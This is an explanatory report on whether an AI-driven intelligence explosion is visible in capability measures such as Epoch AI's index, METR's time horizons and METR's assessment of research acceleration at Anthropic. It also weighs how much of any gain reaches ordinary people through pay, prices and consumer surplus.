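# Is an intelligence explosion visible in measured AI progress, and what has AI given ordinary people?

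## What an intelligence explosion would look like in data, and what counts as a public gain

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI fast enough that progress keeps accelerating. The idea was a thought experiment for decades, but it became a practical question when companies with leading models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, began using those models to do a large part of the companies' research and programming. If an explosion has begun, it should be visible in the records of AI progress that companies and outside researchers keep. Whether it would also improve most people's lives is a separate question, to be answered with data on pay, health, schooling and prices.

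### From Good's machine to the present meaning

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, described the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (printed in 1966), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is one kind of intellectual work, it could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

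Good's argument includes no speeds or units. It also depends on a step that he left implicit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord points out that the designing has to repeat, with one AI system creating a second, the second a third, and so on. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, and it is "full" when it needs no human contribution. Repetition alone does not guarantee an explosion. According to Ord, the gains may fizzle out, multiply the speed of progress by a fixed amount, or escalate.

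"Intelligence explosion" now refers to a rate of change rather than a kind of machine. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term for a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. (AI R&D is the research and engineering by which companies make new models.) They describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Older technologies had similar loops, since better chips run better chip-design tools, but people still did most of the work in each round. The loop speeds up only if each round of improvement outpaces the rising difficulty of the next. A rough calculation by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, puts the loops still below that point but getting stronger. Chan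 and colleagues leave a precise test for an explosion to future work.

### Fast progress, accelerating progress, and AI as the cause

Much of the public argument confuses three different claims. One is that AI progress is fast. A steep straight line on a graph can show fast progress without any acceleration. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) quotes Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, as saying that nobody there had expected "such a straight line" in its best-known measurement.

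A stronger claim is that progress has sped up. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026). The speed-up seemed to come with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as the older kind. They date from 2024, and in January 2025 AI still wrote only a low single-digit percentage of approved code at Anthropic, according to figures cited by Chan and colleagues. So the acceleration was probably real, but AI doing the research can hardly have started it.

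An intelligence explosion would appear in data as acceleration caused by AI itself. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (November 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in previous years, and that the growing use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. For example, an index that used to gain 15 points a year would gain 30, and AI could account for 12 of the 15 extra points.

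Even an acceleration that AI has caused may not continue. Three invented records show what the same index, starting at 100, might do next.

| Record | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Gain in year 3 | Index after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 15 | 30 | 15 | 160 |
| Lasting faster pace | 15 | 30 | 30 | 175 |
| Self-feeding progress | 15 | 30 | 60 | 205 |

All three records stand at 145 at the end of year 2, so no statistical method can tell them apart until the year 3 figures are available. A single, unusually large training budget might produce the one-off jump. A lasting faster pace could come from a new training method that keeps producing gains, or from AI tools that make researchers permanently faster but don't become more helpful over time. In the self-feeding record, each year's models speed up the next year's work by more than the previous year's models did.

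A situation close to the year 2 position arose in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months on the company's own index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd considered four explanations: a fluke (or Anthropic catching up with rivals), a one-time leap in training budget, a general skill at long tasks that would keep producing gains, and researchers whom AI had made much more productive. Todd thought the fluke and the budget most likely, partly because the model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was much larger. But a single data point could not rule out any of the four, and Todd proposed watching, among other things, whether the next one or two big releases also came in above trend.

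Real records are also noisier than invented ones, and small early differences matter a great deal later. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz presses this point in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he warns against plans that work only on one timetable. Suppose that after year 2 the annual gain grows by half each year instead of doubling. Year 3 then brings 45 points rather than 60, a gap that measurement error could partly hide. Over five years, the total rise is about 259 points with the slower growth and 465 with doubling.

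The shape of a progress curve also depends on the scale. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating. But Elo is logarithmic, so a program that gains a steady 100 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth. A sudden break would still be visible after a change of scale, because a slope that doubles overnight doubles on any smoothly related scale. But whether the following year's gain stays at 30 or rises to 60 may depend on the choice of units, which makes self-feeding progress the hardest of the three records to establish from an index alone.

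Even a real explosion would eventually stop accelerating. Ord expects that rounds of improvement can get only so short, because some steps take a minimum amount of time. Progress would then speed up from a human pace, hold steady at a faster pace, and finally level off at some limit. Successive gains on the index might be 15, 30, 60, 60, 60, and later 20 and 5, so data from only the middle period would show a straight line.

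### Three questions for any measurement

Any figure offered as a sign of an explosion therefore has to face these questions:

1. Is there a trend break, a date after which the measure rises or falls at a different rate than before?
2. Is AI the cause, rather than more hardware, more staff, better data or a method that people devised?
3. Does the effect grow from one generation of models to the next?

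Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, can help detect the trend break but are of little use in identifying its cause. Identifying the cause requires knowing how much training compute (the amount of calculation used to train the models) and how many researchers were involved, and how much faster those researchers worked with AI than they would have without it. The companies hold most of this information internally, and Chan and colleagues describe what the companies publish as incomplete and uneven.

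Dividing software progress between people and AI is hard even with good data. In a newsletter essay on the software side of AI progress, Epoch AI's best guess was that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The essay adds that much of this reduction may come from better training data, or from a few old ideas that help more as models get bigger. If researchers cannot yet say within a factor of ten how fast software improves, their estimates of how much people and AI each contribute will be even rougher. Answering the question about growth would require repeating these estimates for several generations of models.

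### How a model is made

It also matters which part of a model has improved. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous amount of text, and a computer adjusts the numbers slightly after every prediction to make the right continuation more likely. The result, called a base model, can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. It is scored by its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Training runs can last three months or more.

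The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best on well-specified tasks, where a program or a clear rubric can tell success from failure, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. There is no such test for advice to a grieving friend. The measures that showed acceleration in Epoch AI's April study relied heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth measure, built from a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though its record was short.

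Once people start using the model, its numbers normally stay fixed. It can still do better by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, though this takes more computing for each question. Companies also add software that lets the model run programs, search for information and pass work to other copies of itself. A model that works through a long task in this way is called an agent.

A benchmark score reflects all these stages, while pretraining loss reflects only one. Epoch AI could not say which change caused the speed-up it found, because heavier reinforcement learning, more computing at the time of use and written reasoning all arrived within a few months. The stages also differ in how quickly one improvement can lead to another. Ord estimates that this takes seconds for the software around a model, months for pretraining and decades for a new way of making chips. The fastest loops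 improve only a small part of what makes a model good, and Ord expects them to stop yielding gains soon if nothing else improves.

### From a capable model to a better life

None of these measurements shows whether anyone is better off. Ordinary people, in this report, are those who neither build AI nor own much of it. They include a nurse whose pension fund holds a few shares in a chipmaker, but not an engineer at an AI company or a large investor. Gains to builders and owners are easy to see in salaries and share prices, but they are little evidence of whether anyone else is better off.

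A capable model can fail to improve a person's life at any of several steps. The person first needs access, which means a device, a connection, and a service they can afford in a language they read. They then have to use it for something that matters to them, and well enough to get a sound answer. That use has to improve some outcome, such as health, learning, income or free time. The person's net gain is the share of that improvement they keep, minus subscription fees, hours spent correcting errors, harm from bad advice, and losses such as a lost job or a higher electricity bill.

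Laboratory progress affects some of these steps more than others. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI may get better at the narrow tasks of AI research without getting better at the wider range of paid work, in which case an index could rise sharply while outcomes barely change. Physical and institutional delays also slow the gains. Chan and colleagues give the example of vaccines, where AI may speed up the design but someone still has to manufacture the doses, ship them and inject them one person at a time. Or suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test and approve. Even if AI eliminated the design time, patients would still wait eight years. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay on its own use of AI in research, Anthropic expects such bottlenecks to set the pace of change that most people experience, even if AI comes to build its successors unaided.

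People could also gain a good deal from AI without an intelligence explosion. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if models never improved again, because so few organisations have integrated the models that already exist.

Productivity figures don't show how much of a gain reaches ordinary people. Suppose a firm employs 100 clerks at $50,000 a year, and AI lets it do the same work with 80, saving $1 million a year. Each year, the firm spends $200,000 of the saving on raises for the remaining clerks and $300,000 on lower prices, and the owners keep $500,000. Pass-through, the share that reaches workers as pay or customers as lower prices, is one half. If the 20 clerks who left each take six months to find a job at their old salary, they lose $25,000 each, or $500,000 in total, so ordinary people as a group gain nothing in the first year. In the second year they gain $500,000,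 although the firm's accounts show the same $1 million saving in both years.

Some benefits, such as a free chatbot's help with a tenant's letter to a landlord, add nothing to wages and almost nothing to recorded spending. Their value is consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay. An AI company's revenue doesn't include this surplus because it measures only what customers paid.

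## The public record: capability indexes and task length

Two public measures cover enough years and models to show whether the pace of AI progress has changed. Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete. Both began rising faster in 2024, and the record scores of November 2026 may mean that the ECI has sped up again.

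### How the ECI combines many tests

A single benchmark is informative for only a few years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. The ECI links old and new benchmarks through item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has one ability, C. Each benchmark has one difficulty, D, and a steepness, a, which is how sharply scores on it rise as models improve. The expected score is

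1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores at once. No model has to sit every test, though Epoch AI normally requires results from at least four.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, models with index scores of 130, 140, 150 and 160 should score about 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The step from 150 to 160 adds only 15 percentage points, but on an equally steep benchmark with a difficulty of 160 it would raise the score from 27% to 50%. The index can therefore keep rising after models approach a perfect score on an individual test.

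The formula depends on C and D only through the difference between them. The expected scores would stay the same if Epoch AI added 1,000 to every ability and difficulty, or if it doubled all those numbers and halved every steepness. Test results therefore can't determine the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets both by convention, placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The 20 points between them are a yardstick for other gaps and don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

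Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds results and refits the index, so a lead of a point or two means little. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in the data up to December 2025, but GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1 in the data of September 2026.

### Testing for a speed-up

A flexible enough curve will fit almost any past record, so a good fit is weak evidence of acceleration. In April 2026, Epoch AI instead tested eight curves on how well they predicted later results. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to early data only (for the ECI, models up to June 2024) and measured how far it missed the results of the next six months. It then added one more AI model to the early data and repeated the process.

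The four measures were the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test. On the first three, a single straight line from 2023 onward predicted badly. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models, predicted best. This result held when Epoch AI filled in a value for every day between one record model and the next, so it did not depend on releases becoming more frequent.

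The pair of lines had an advantage because Epoch AI had sorted the models into two kinds beforehand. Several curves that bend steadily upward also predicted well on individual measures. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it could not show whether the pace increased once or kept increasing.

WeirdML V2, which tightly limits attempts and tools, was the exception. A single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their recent training at this kind of work. If so, progress sped up in the areas that companies trained for, though the test's record is too short to be sure.

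### Why Epoch AI's slopes differ

Epoch AI has published two sets of figures for the 2024 trend break on the ECI. They seem inconsistent mostly because Epoch AI fitted the trend lines differently.

| | Analysis of data to December 2025 | Analysis of data from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First models covered | December 2021 | March 2023 |
| How the record is divided | By date | By kind of model |
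| Lines must meet | Yes | No |
| Slower pace, points a year | 8.3 | 6 |
| Faster pace, points a year | 15.5 | 14 |

Epoch AI tested thousands of possible break dates in the longer record and found the best fit at 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The period of slower progress before the break includes the rapid climb to GPT-4. The best score rose about 22 points between Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, and GPT-4 in March 2023, and then less than 3 points in the fourteen months to GPT-4o. Epoch AI urges caution with scores from before 2023, and Gopher's could be anywhere from 82 to 110. Still, some of the contrast at the break comes from an unusually slow year after GPT-4.

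The later Epoch AI analysis starts with GPT-4, which removes the early climb and lowers the slower pace to 6 points. It also allows for a jump in scores when reasoning models begin. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning model, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the slower line at about 132.6. A method that forces the two lines to meet has to treat this jump as part of the slope, which makes the break look earlier. The reasoning line, if extended backwards, crosses the slower one in February 2024, so an estimated break in April is about what we would expect from a jump in September.

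The older data also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 132.3 points in May 2024. In the newer data, the May version scores 127.2 and the September version scores near 132, which is another reason to distrust the April date. The size of the speed-up depends less on these choices. In the longer record, the faster pace is 1.85 times the slower, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The later ratio of a little over two is well inside that interval. A break of some kind is likely but not certain. When Epoch AI resampled its frontier models, a single straight line did better on the stricter of its two criteria about one time in five.

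### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon has a unit that anyone can understand, which the ECI lacks. METR arrives at it in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. Where nobody succeeded, METR estimates the length.
2. A model attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds at each.
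3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the success rate to the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The hours are human working time, not how long the model runs. A five-hour horizon also doesn't mean the model can be trusted with any five-hour job. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%.

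Those two figures determine the whole curve, which is shallow. Doubling the task length, to about 9 hours 40 minutes, lowers the expected success rate only to 40%, and halving the original length raises it only to 60%. An error of ten percentage points in the measured success rate can therefore double or halve the horizon.

The trend over several years is easier to establish than any one reading. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these horizons at 50% success:

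| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, the horizon doubled about every six months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled in just under three and a half months on average. METR's own estimate for the older trend was seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's revised figures of early 2026, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, up from threefold a year before 2024. The post attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that kind of training accounted for a sizeable share of compute spending.

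### The ceiling on the task suite

METR needs tasks that a model usually fails to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. But the larger set soon became too easy as well. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR's interval for that model's task length ran from 5 to 66 hours.

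Given this uncertainty, the doubling time since o1 could be anywhere from nearly five months, if the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, to two months, if it was 66 hours. Both are shorter than the earlier doubling time of six months, so the data support a speed-up since 2024 in either case. They don't establish a further speed-up in early 2026, because that depends on measurements that METR itself called extremely noisy.

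Claude Mythos Preview then reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described this as the upper edge of METR's range. METR had too few tasks above that length to fit the curve reliably, so a model with a true horizon of 20 hours would have looked much like one with a horizon of 60.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months. The slowdown that the forum post expected had not happened, but the doubling time had not shortened again either, as it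 would if progress on this measure were speeding up further progress.

Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both tasks require judgment, as does choosing which experiment an AI company should run next.

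### Do the scores of late 2026 break the line?

Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the ECI, above the earlier trend. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Six days later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

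Epoch AI fitted the reasoning line to models released through June 2026, so later models can be tested against it. Extended to 12 November, the line gives a score of 168.0, with a 90% interval for the next record model from 164.5 to 174.1. A score of 174 is at the top of that range, and a model would score that high about one time in twenty if the old pace had continued. It is 6 points above the line, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year.

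The jump looks less dramatic when the months before it are included. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and no model in the September data had passed it, although the trend line had risen to about 165 by the end of August. The pace from June to November was about 27 points a year, roughly twice the usual 14, but that period starts just before a lull and ends on a record. The pace was about 21 points a year if we start instead from GPT-5.2 Pro, which was almost exactly on the trend line in December 2025. That is still well above the usual pace, but this period also ends on the record, and the index may have shifted slightly between the two sets of scores.

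Two companies reached 174 within days of each other, so the result is less likely to be a fluke in one model's tests. The two scores aren't independent, though, because rivals buy similar chips and pursue similar methods. For now the scores are a strong hint of a second break in the trend. The old trend line would reach 174 around mid-April 2027. If 174 is still the record then, November's jump will have been scatter or expected progress that came early. The old pace will no longer fit the data if several more models score well above the line before that date.

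### Objections to the scales

As with chess ratings, equal differences in ECI scores do not necessarily correspond to equal differences in ability. This affects the ratio of the two slopes, because the older models mostly have lower scores.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 136.6 in September 2024, and the best non-reasoning model reached about the same level only in February 2025. A different scale would change the scores but not the order of these events, so the comparison supports the jump, though not the steeper slope that followed. METR's record is better evidence for the slope because it measures tasks in hours, a unit that stays the same from year to year. Saying that the doubling time halved still treats a move from one hour to two as equal to a move from ten to twenty, but that convention is easy to inspect.

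In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors matter by recalculating the figures with uncertain human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting the people who failed would raise horizons by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the times by the same amount doesn't affect how fast the horizons grow. A proportional error that grows with task length would affect the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the longest tasks would look too short. The data needed to check this are not public.

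Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, considers 50% success a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he adds that the graph covers only software, and that much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters rather than from the models themselves. The success threshold matters more for deciding whether to rely on a model than for judging whether progress is accelerating, since the graph at 80% success has much the same shape at a lower level. The two graphs don't always match, though, as Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but did no better than older models at 80%.

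A more damaging objection is that benchmark tasks often lack the difficulties of real work. METR has acknowledged that its original tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource and rarely have consequences for a mistake. When Epoch AI gave six models, including the two leaders on the ECI, tasks from its own staff's work, Hong found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October, agents inside the company completed only 46% of research tasks estimated at two to four hours.

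These results show that a week-long horizon does not mean a model can work dependably for a week. They limit the scope of the speed-up but don't remove it, because it compares models with earlier models on the same kinds of task. Programming and mathematics are a large part of AI research, so faster progress in those fields alone could speed up the development of new models, at least until judgment about what to build became the bottleneck.

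The agreement between the measures is also weaker than it looks. The ECI and the mathematics index both draw on Epoch AI's archive of benchmark results, so they probably share tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the rule gives a doubling about every four months, close to METR's figure. But the rule comes from comparing ECI scores with time horizons for the models METR had tested, so the match partly follows from how the rule was derived.

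METR's tasks and human timings provide a separate check. Epoch AI's method shows progress speeding up in 2024 on both METR's data and the ECI, by 40% from October on the former and by about 90% from April on the latter. But companies train all their models hardest on programming and mathematics, so scores can rise together even on tests with no questions in common. Three measures out of four are therefore closer to two pieces of evidence, both largely from programming and mathematics.

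### What caused the 2024 break

Progress sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which people developed while AI was still writing very little of Anthropic's code. So progress on these measures can roughly double in speed without AI doing much of the research, and another such speedup would not by itself prove that AI was the cause.

After the break, from September 2024 to June 2026, the best ECI scores fit a straight line, even though coding agents became everyday tools for AI researchers in that period. A powerful feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, should have bent the line visibly upward. Perhaps the agents' help was still small, or perhaps it only offset the growing difficulty of each further gain.

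However, companies' best models may be unreleased, and the public record would miss them. Zvi believes that an AI-driven acceleration is under way, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he accepts that results from public models alone could be read as a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. The case for a break in October 2025 relies on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes models the company has not released.

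## METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI now speeds up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The nonprofit judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

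### Access and redactions

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, programming records and spending on AI agents. Zvi quotes a longer list, which includes the progress of pretraining and reinforcement learning over time and staff surveys on how much AI helps. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring research speed met the METR team often. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

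METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. The findings did depend on the removed material. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

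Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that disclosing them would show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it applies most strongly to the causes of the speed-up, which matter most in deciding whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

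Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, but most of the staff on the project came to believe in one after seeing the internal data. This gives the redacted evidence some weight, because people are more believable when they reach a conclusion they did not expect. However, METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together.

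METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. A company in that position has reasons to look fast as well as safe. METR's estimate was at least higher than the ones Anthropic had already published.

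### The October 2025 trend break

The main unredacted evidence is Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI. METR found that Anthropic's models gained roughly 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained roughly 29 points a year since. It estimates the ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the recent pace could be from about 22 to 42 points a year.

The result depends heavily on models the public has not used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026 and the other two between August and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the ratio of 1.7 in Anthropic's own document on Claude Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models, because METR's figure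 includes the newest unreleased models.

METR also repeated the calculation with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that almost every version showed progress at around twice the old pace. The full range was 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace.

Epoch AI's public scores show why such a ratio is hard to estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. If the pace changed in mid-October 2025, the ratio depends on the score of Anthropic's best model at that time. The table shows the ratio for four possible scores.

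| Assumed score in October 2025 | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | 17 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 150 | 15 | 22 | 1.5 |
| 147 | 13 | 25 | 2.0 |
| 144 | 11 | 28 | 2.6 |

Lowering the middle score by three points, which is less than three months of progress at the old pace, raises the ratio from 1.5 to 2. The lower score makes the early line flatter and the late line steeper, so any error in it affects both slopes. METR used many more models than the three data points here, which makes its estimate more stable, but its result is sensitive in the same way.

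Benchmarks that have become too easy add to the problem. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score close to the maximum. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to less than one point of ability on the index, while a rise from 95% to 97% corresponds to more than five. A few badly written questions can therefore shift the newest models' index scores by several points, and those models determine the recent slope.

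METR's overall judgement of about 2 is separate from the figure of 1.9 because it also draws on the evidence that Anthropic removed. METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were nearer 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval on the AECI, as it should be, because a confidence interval covers the scatter of scores around a line but not the possibility that the line measures the wrong thing. Two years of work would bring 2.6 years of progress at the old pace if the ratio were 1.3, and six years if it were 3.

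### The case for AI as the cause

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but it had also been doing so before October 2025. Steady growth in compute helps explain why the index rises, but it can't explain why the index began to rise faster.

Other causes are harder to rule out. According to Rodriguez's summary, a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but none explains why it has lasted. The timing also fits AI assistance, since the speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But timing alone is weak evidence, because many things change at an AI company in any given month.

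One researcher told METR in an interview that Anthropic had found very promising directions only because people could hand Claude ten ideas at once and see which ones worked. AI could plausibly speed up research this way without having good ideas of its own. If one idea in twenty succeeds, testing ten ideas a month instead of two cuts the average wait for a success from ten months to two.

In polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the whole company had sped up by close to that much, the AECI would be rising far faster than it is.

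METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because they were informal votes on Slack, the company's messaging system, and people answered them with little effort. According to Infobae, METR's more basic reason was that speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. Suppose a research project takes 24 days, with 12 spent on programming and analysis and 12 on waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the first half 12 times as fast, the project takes 13 days, an overall speed-up of 1.85 times. With a sixfold gain it would take 14 days, so the doubling in the poll result saves only one day in this example.

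The question is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which discusses an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, defines such a gain as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without any AI, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, thought a gain of that kind very unlikely. An employee who answers "four times" or "12 times" may instead be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most, or of work they would never have done by hand.

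METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of evidence in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to a staff survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It asked for larger surveys with better questions. The October polls don't seem to have been much better.

From this and unpublished evidence, METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The percentage applies only to the extra speed, so AI would be responsible for about 11 of the 14 additional points a year. By this estimate, the index would rise by about 18 points a year without AI, and AI makes Anthropic's current progress about 1.6 times as fast. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain, and the public version of its report gives little of the reasoning behind the figure.

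METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, so the figure does not mean that AI does 80% of the research. People still directed the work and used AI as an assistant, although by August Claude was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under supervision. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested more independent contributions could come soon. At the time of the assessment, Anthropic's AI-assisted research was getting faster, which is an early stage of recursive self-improvement but still some way from the full kind.

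METR's attribution can be reconciled with Anthropic's account from spring 2026, when the company credited the gains of Claude Mythos Preview to human research and not to help from AI. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. Much of the work on a model that appeared in spring would have taken place in the earlier period.

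But if human research started the faster pace and AI now sustains it, the human contribution to the extra speed must have shrunk about as fast as the AI contribution grew. Otherwise the index would have bent upward a second time. This is possible, since a breakthrough usually yields less as researchers use it up. The index may also have bent again, which METR considers possible. A reader can't tell from the AECI alone whether AI has taken over from human research or a single human advance is still producing gains.

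### Was Anthropic only catching up?

When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Adding rivals' models can change the ratio even if Anthropic's scores stay the same, because the extra scores change the estimated difficulty of each benchmark. METR said the difference between the two ratios may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

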